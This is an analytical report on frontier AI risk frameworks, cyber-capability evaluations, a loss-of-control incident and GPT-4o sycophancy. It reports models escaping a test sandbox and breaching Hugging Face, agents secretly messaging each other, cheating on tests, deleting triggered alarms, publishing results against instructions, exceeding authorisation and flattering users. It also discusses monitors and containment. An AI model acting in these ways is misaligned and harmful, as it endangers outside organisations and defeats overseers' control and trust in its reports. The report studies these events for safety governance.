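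Testers in this domain assess whether a model could carry out a damaging attack, or do enough of the work that many more people could. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) distinguishes sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or large-scale disruption from ordinary abuse such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware. By that standard, a gang locking one hospital's records is ordinary abuse, and OpenAI is more worried about a model that lets the gang attack hundreds of hospitals at once.

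OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills. The attackers had to find serious flaws they could exploit, run an operation from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden.

### From questions to simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and has had to make its tests harder several times. It began by questioning models in a chat window. This is quick and cheap, but a model that can explain an attack may not be able to carry it out. AISI then added capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

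According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models also improved on such exercises, from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November.

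These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. The attack on this range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

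Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

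Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and six with a rate between about 26 and 88 per cent, so the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems, gives better evidence that the model improved. The first version couldn't complete it, but the later one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

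As with the stages of a biological attack, small gains at each step multiply. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to finish three attempts in ten, and at 98.4 per cent to finish six in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, but scores on separate exercises may still be of little use in predicting when a model is about to complete whole attacks.

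The range is also easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, which has no human defenders and lacks the usual defensive software. The model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it had access, but it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* cites this uncertainty as a reason to reserve judgement on Anthropic's warnings about the model.

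AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It is developing ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond to incidents, which should also make the results more relevant to real organisations.

### High as a precaution

In November 2025, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High for cyber, but expected models to cross that threshold soon. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

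OpenAI used a separate test for each of the three skills. Professional-level capture-the-flag exercises measured whether the model could find and exploit flaws. A public benchmark of flawed web applications measured consistency, and a set of simulated networks measured whether the model could run an attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, although it only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the first test and scored slightly higher on the second, at 90 per cent against 87.

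The clearest improvement was on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80 per cent) and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 (53 per cent). Four of the scenarios were new. On the 11 older ones, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 (91 per cent) and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8, so without the new scenarios the test would have had almost no room to show further improvement. Adding harder scenarios kept the test useful, but it also means that readers cannot directly compare the percentages in successive system cards.

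OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeded only one time in ten would still pass about 81 per cent of the time. The pass rate therefore shows what a model can do at its best, which is useful for ruling out a capability, but it is a poor measure of how often an attack would work.

OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the tests left out much of what makes real attacks difficult. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario in which too many alarms temporarily lock the attacker out. In an early attempt, it had exploited an oversight in the test set-up to delete the alarms it had triggered, and OpenAI had to repair the test. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also tried GPT-5.3-Codex on longer, more realistic scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

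The rating did not delay a general release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitored its use. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company automatically sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Anyone who logged in could use the advanced cyber abilities by default, but people who frequently used the riskier ones had to verify their identity.

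### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What the level means | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
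| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | General release with refusals, monitoring and some identity checks |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out for Astra | The model can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | A pause for internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent |
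| 1 September | Astra rated Critical | Same as above | Release began two days later, with advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers |

OpenAI needed new evidence for the higher level, so it adopted a benchmark in which models turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning setting. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then made a second version from 20 flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

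OpenAI also relied on expert judgement, the most demanding kind of test. Its specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and asked it to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The specialists found that that copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the core of the operating system within 12 hours.

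A test on real, current software has no answer key that a model could have memorised, and it can't saturate while the software still has undiscovered flaws. But it takes skilled people and a lot of time, so OpenAI can cover only a few targets. Outsiders also have trouble checking the results, because OpenAI withheld the product names to protect systems that might still be vulnerable.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some outside evidence. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 9 of the 10 longer scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none in that suite in February. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

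This last result doesn't clearly meet a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's specialists had tested a browser and an operating system, and two targets may not count as many. But Irregular had also seen Astra find unknown flaws in phones and cloud databases. OpenAI had to judge how many targets were enough and how well defended they had to be. It was safer to risk a mistaken Critical rating, because an unnecessary restriction is easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous tool.

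OpenAI's rule was to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards, but it paused only part of the work on Astra. It stopped internal activities that did not meet its new security rules and held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra, then restarted the largest on 28 August. Four days later, it declared Astra Critical and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so the rule may never have required a complete halt. A company can avoid a halt by specifying its safeguards while it still "cannot rule out" a level, before it confirms that level. This is a reasonable way to prepare, but it makes the earlier, less formal finding more important than the confirmation.

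Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI monitored Astra whenever it used tools, to guard against malicious users and against the model attacking systems on its own initiative. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists further changes inside the company, such as encrypting the model's files and requiring it to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it.

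Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical, so a much more dangerous successor to Astra would get the same rating as Astra. OpenAI is rewriting this version.

### What the pace means for a yearly review

AISI tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months.

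A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The table shows what the two estimates would mean for a model that starts with a 16-minute horizon, and for a test suite whose hardest tasks are four times as long as the best model's current horizon.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 16-minute horizon after a year | Time until models reach the suite's hardest tasks |
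|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 16 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 9.4 months |

Suppose testers build this suite in January and review it every January. At the slower pace, it still works at the first review. At the faster pace, models catch up with the hardest tasks in October, and for the rest of the year testers can tell only that the best models are above the top of the scale. Testers who had planned for the slower pace would also find models working on tasks twice as long as they expected. For models to improve no more between reviews than they would in a year at the slower pace, testers would have to review the suite every seven months.

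AISI soon found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks longer than eight hours, and the longest task in the suite is only 12 hours. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with up to 100 million on its ranges. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, but the limit also means that the trend understates what they can do.

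The doubling times are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Leaving out any one model moves the faster doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or yearly growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times. Results on software tasks from METR, a research organisation, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. However, a model that can handle tasks six times as long isn't necessarily six times as dangerous. AISI cautions that its trend can't predict when models will reach a particular threshold or how they will perform against well-defended systems.

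A yearly review is less of a problem for the list of domains than for the tests, because "cyber" remains a suitable heading as models become more capable. Ratings can change much faster. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating 208 days after its first High one. Someone who checked only each January would have found no High model in 2026 and a Critical one in 2027, with no chance to learn from the months in between.

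Reviewing at each new release would help, but the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name and came about a month apart. AISI notes that its view of the best models' abilities can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. A developer would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever a model's abilities change, including between versions with the same name.

### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

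Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has no threshold for cyber, although the company had considered one. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability that needed ongoing assessment. It hadn't decided where to set a threshold or which safeguards to require, and planned to settle this in a later version. It thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. Meanwhile, it would consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider giving different users different levels of access.

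In version 3.4, Anthropic says the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Its examples of catastrophic harm include existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. This general explanation doesn't settle why the policy leaves out cyber in particular. An attack on power grids or international finance might well destabilise global systems, and OpenAI includes critical infrastructure and finance in its scenarios for catastrophic cyber harm.

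Because the policy has no threshold for cyber, Anthropic may include it in its regular Risk Reports but doesn't have to. The reports must cover at least the threats that have thresholds. The company also promises an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, but the risks it names here are weapons, misalignment and automated research. Strong hacking skills could still count under the misalignment threshold, since they might help a model sabotage its developer, but that wouldn't cover a criminal who used the model against someone else.

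Cyber nevertheless seems to have shaped the release of Mythos Preview. Quinn reports that Anthropic suggested the model was too dangerous for public release. Anthropic announced it together with Project Glasswing. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI developers. By September 2026, according to the analyst firm Futurum's report *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic also kept the most cyber-capable configurations of its newer models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, behind a separate access tier. This resembles the tiered access Anthropic was considering in version 2.2, even though the cyber entry had since been removed.

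A domain can therefore affect a release without being on the formal list. Anthropic held back a model even though the company had no formal cyber threshold. Being on the list also doesn't guarantee a strict decision. OpenAI gave every logged-in user access to the advanced cyber abilities of a model it treated as High.

However, a formal threshold commits a company before it knows which product will be affected. OpenAI published its requirements for a High cyber model ten months before it released one. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview applied only to that model, and its policy doesn't require it to treat an equally capable successor the same way. If Anthropic released such a model without restrictions, an employee who thought this reckless could complain but couldn't cite a cyber threshold as evidence that the company had broken its policy.

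Anthropic gave the strongest reason for not having a threshold in 2025, when it said that defenders may benefit from the same abilities as attackers, but this mainly bears on which safeguards a threshold should trigger. A hospital's security staff need to find a flaw before a gang does, so a rule that kept capable models from everyone would leave them worse off. OpenAI has a threshold and still gives trusted defenders more access than other users, and Anthropic could do the same.

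## Loss of control: when testing itself caused harm

In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models got out of the closed environment that the company had built for the test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. This harm occurred while OpenAI was still measuring what the models could do, whereas domain lists are generally based on the assumption that danger begins with release, after the developer has finished measuring and decided whether other people may use the model.

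Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, then in force, mostly followed this order. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI also required safeguards during development if a model reached the Critical level, whether or not it planned a release. At the High level, the requirements mainly covered release and large-scale use by staff.

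Developers had already given some attention to the period before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that such policies usually include tests during training and conditions for halting development. But these commitments cover what a developer does with a test result, and the harm in July happened while the test was still running.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

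The models involved had no safeguards. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) identifies them as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, about the same size as Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. Astra was not involved, although OpenAI announced its worries about Astra's cyber abilities only weeks later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company on this.

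OpenAI investigated with the security firm CrowdStrike and published its findings on 26 August, calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own reports. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI found that agents it had meant to keep apart left messages for one another during the test. Transformer says that the models cheated on the test and that Hugging Face hosts the answers.

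There were other cases that summer. Transformer reports that OpenAI had disclosed another incident a day before it announced its models' role in the break-in. In that incident, another unreleased model got onto the internet and published its benchmark results, despite instructions to keep them private. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) puts the number of companies at three.

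When companies in other industries test unreleased products, usually only their own staff are at risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that these incidents were more like a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people on the ground.

A capability test can also be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model. Thorough elicitation means removing refusals and supplying tools, so testers run the most capable and least restrained version of the model before anybody knows how capable it is. The only protection left is the environment around it. Transformer adds that an employee could misuse such a version, or an outsider could steal it, even if the model itself does nothing wrong.

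### Which domain should have caught it

Cyber is the obvious domain for this incident, because OpenAI was running a cyber test and the agents used cyber skills. But a high score would have shown only that they could break into a company, not that they would do so unasked. To find that out, testers have to watch what a model does when an unauthorised route would help it finish a task. Such a test can give a worrying result even for a model with mediocre hacking skills.

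OpenAI had included part of this risk in its cyber domain, which mentions models that get past the company's own sandboxes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* (2026) reproduces the entry for the Critical level, which lists OpenAI's infrastructure among the systems an attack might hit. At the High level, however, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a research model taking a test doesn't clearly count as deployed, even if many copies are running.

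The conduct fits better under two of OpenAI's Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The agents kept working for more than a day between leaving their environment and breaching Hugging Face, and they evaded controls meant to contain them. But Research Categories have no thresholds, so no earlier result in either could have required OpenAI to stop the test or add protection.

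OpenAI did cover loss of control in another document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal duties, says that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, as well as from cyber and CBRN risks, and that its assessments may take place during development. The test still went ahead in July without adequate protection.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more basic explanation. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Pachocki said that with AI, "you should expect the unexpected."

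A better list of domains would not necessarily have prevented this mistake. OpenAI ran the test to measure the model's capabilities, but it chose the test's precautions based on how capable it already thought the model was. Any developer that matches precautions to measured ability has this problem with the first measurement. It can assume the worst until the results are in, or base the precautions on an earlier, safer measurement. OpenAI has since moved toward both approaches.

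### New rules before a new list

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models OpenAI intended to release.

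OpenAI also now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

The rule for models at Sol's level doesn't depend on a result in any domain, so it protects a test before the test produces a score. But the wider monitoring of Astra followed from a result in the cyber domain.

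OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitoring system in place. Business Today reported in October that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a replay of a known incident is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system.

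In a new incident on 20 September, a model in training reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes in the August rule. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

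OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, citing the document's age as one reason. Most of it dates from December 2023 and, according to Constantin, no longer suits the systems OpenAI is building. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its changes as part of a wider tightening of standards, not solely a response to the break-in.

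At the end of November 2026, version 2 was apparently still in force, with the same three Tracked Categories and none for loss of control. By then, OpenAI had changed much of its pre-release process through separate announcements.

One of these concerned safety cases. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, covering how to train models to act as intended, contain them and monitor them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to internal use or public release. Under the guidelines, developers should, for example, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, set a level at which this blocks further progress, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards.

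OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. By 18 November, it was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. An aircraft's design is mostly settled by the time its maker argues that it is safe, but a safety case for training has to cover weeks in which the model is still changing, so evidence from the first week may no longer apply in the third.

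### A release stopped by conduct

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it told users about the work it had done. Neither is a Tracked Category, and no threshold in version 2 required OpenAI to hold back a model for such conduct.

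Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persevering. Customers want that, but a model that persists through obstacles may also persist against deliberate restrictions. A developer that tests only whether tasks are completed would see this as an improvement.

### Reviews at three stages

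On 18 November, OpenAI described how its protections change as a model moves from research to staff use and then to public use. The table is based on the Japanese summary of that announcement.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment, with no live internet during training | Isolation and monitoring | Evaluations of the model's alignment, and repeated attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to escape |
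| Internal use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misconduct, some of them based on records of real programming work |
| External release | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, filters and investigations after the fact | More safety tests, a system card, outside testing for the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use |

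OpenAI considers the move from research to internal use a large change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the company's own systems. Version 2 might not reflect that change, since the model's abilities could be the same before and after the move. Reviewing models at each stage makes their access part of the assessment, much as Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings does.

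The two kinds of review can work together. A domain test might show that a model is good at hacking, and the stage review would then have to consider whether that model should have access to the company's source code. But the stages have no published levels comparable to High and Critical. OpenAI says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision. Outsiders can check a model's rating against the wording of a threshold, but they have much less to go on when judging whether protections are sufficient.

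Outside assessors may partly fill this gap. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern models in training and internal use, which outsiders have rarely been able to examine. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), describes Apollo's part in some detail. For four months, a team of six will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether anyone would notice. It will assess four claims:

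- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claims support one another. For instance, if the fourth is false, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence for the third. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

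### Limits on general ability

All these changes still base the decision partly on a model's abilities in particular domains. Another option is to limit how capable models can be overall, and require better safeguards before anyone builds a model beyond the limit.

Pachocki argued for this on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). His measure, perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually follow probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the log-perplexity is

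−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Suppose that a passage has two tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50 per cent and 12.5 per cent. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better.

The table shows some of the scores Pachocki published. The second column converts them into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

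| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

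Pachocki's case rests largely on the last row. He expects the next models to have important new abilities, but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Domain tests can't help with an ability nobody has thought to test. A general measure would at least show that a model had gone beyond what developers were familiar with, and they could take more care before finding out what it could do.

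Measuring perplexity is also far less likely to cause an incident than running a cyber exercise, because a model can predict text without tools, a target or an internet connection. Pachocki doesn't claim this as an advantage, but it is one after July. OpenAI could use the measurement to decide how tightly to contain a cyber exercise.

But the scores don't show where to set a limit. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers set a domain threshold by starting from a particular harm and working back to the abilities it requires, but a score of 0.70 isn't tied to any harm. They would have to choose the limit largely by judgement, and might only learn afterwards that it was too high or too low.

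The scores are also hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki concedes, because developers train on different data and measure on different texts. OpenAI used its own internal code, and a rival's model might score worse on it simply because it was trained on less code of that kind.

Even the way a model divides text into tokens affects the result. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so the logarithms for the whole file add up to the same total, 8,000. If the first model divides the file into 10,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second divides it into 9,000, its log-perplexity is about 0.89. The difference is slightly larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but it wouldn't correct for differences in training data.

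The measure also misses a great deal of progress. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. In that period, OpenAI began to treat models as High for biology. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have reflected that change.

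Computing power, another general measure, has the opposite weakness, since a limit on it would miss gains in how efficiently it is used. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better guide to pace because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from such gains. Perplexity captures them in the first phase of training.

### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

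Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on Pachocki's essay.

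Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which would account for reasoning and other improvements that perplexity misses. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can reliably monitor a model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This requirement would apply whether the model was hacking, designing a virus or doing mathematics. It would also address part of what went wrong in July, if developers turned the monitors on.

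They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. This concern is broader than the one behind most domain lists, because it applies even if nobody misuses the model and the model doesn't misbehave. That breadth also makes the proposal harder to turn into a test, since a developer would have to show that people still understood the AI well enough.

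Their main reason for a shared standard is competition. OpenAI says its pause in September had real downsides, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules. A common limit would help only if rivals accepted it and someone could check that they followed it.

The plan gives little detail on these points. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. In the same article, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. The Greek outlet Infocom, citing TechCrunch, adds that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and that the November proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open.

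### Using a general threshold to trigger domain tests

A developer can use both general limits and risk domains. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the best, uses cheap general tests to decide when expensive domain tests are needed.

A company following the template would treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk only if it met three conditions. The model would have to score below set levels on every general benchmark listed, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It would also have to score below a second set of levels on inexpensive tests in weapons, cyber and AI research. Finally, the company must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. If a model failed any condition, the company would begin full testing by domain and prepare the matching safeguards.

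The last condition covers specialized risks that any general measure can miss. A model trained on genetic sequences could be poor at conversation and mathematics but still useful for designing a pathogen. General tests would not flag it, so the template treats its training data as a warning sign.

METR suggests levels below the best models of early 2024, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not use the example as it stands. METR also cautions that the later stages may be inadequate for the most advanced developers. A leading developer could still use the same structure with different numbers. It might use perplexity and a few reasoning tests to decide when a new model needs the strictest containment, and then run the cyber and biology tests under that containment.

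The template also includes steps to take before a model exists. A company that wanted to train its leading model further would first write a safety case, using earlier results and the way scores rise with computing power, to show that the next model would not cross a dangerous threshold without the right safeguards. A third party would have to approve the safety case, and the company could not train beyond what it allowed. Such a forecast could easily be too low, given that in July OpenAI misjudged a model it had already built.

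## Flattery and emotional reliance: tests added after harm to users

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

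The new framework didn't help here because the update hadn't made the model better at weapons, hacking or AI research. OpenAI had chosen those domains by forecasting catastrophes, but it added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance after seeing how its products affected users.

### What OpenAI checked before the update

In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes its usual checks and explains why they failed.

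| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers felt it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | None of them measured sycophancy |
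| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score that guides the model's reinforcement learning. This weakened the main part of the score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. The A/B test also relied on what users liked, so it was unlikely to reveal that they were favoring sycophantic replies.

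OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has an entire section on it. But OpenAI had no test of whether new models followed that section before release. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI also says it hadn't focused on people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

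OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers despite a few testers' misgivings, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In May 2025, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI admitted that it had reviewed general behaviour less rigorously and less formally than the risks it tracked.

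### The additions of October 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that the model gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but said its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations.

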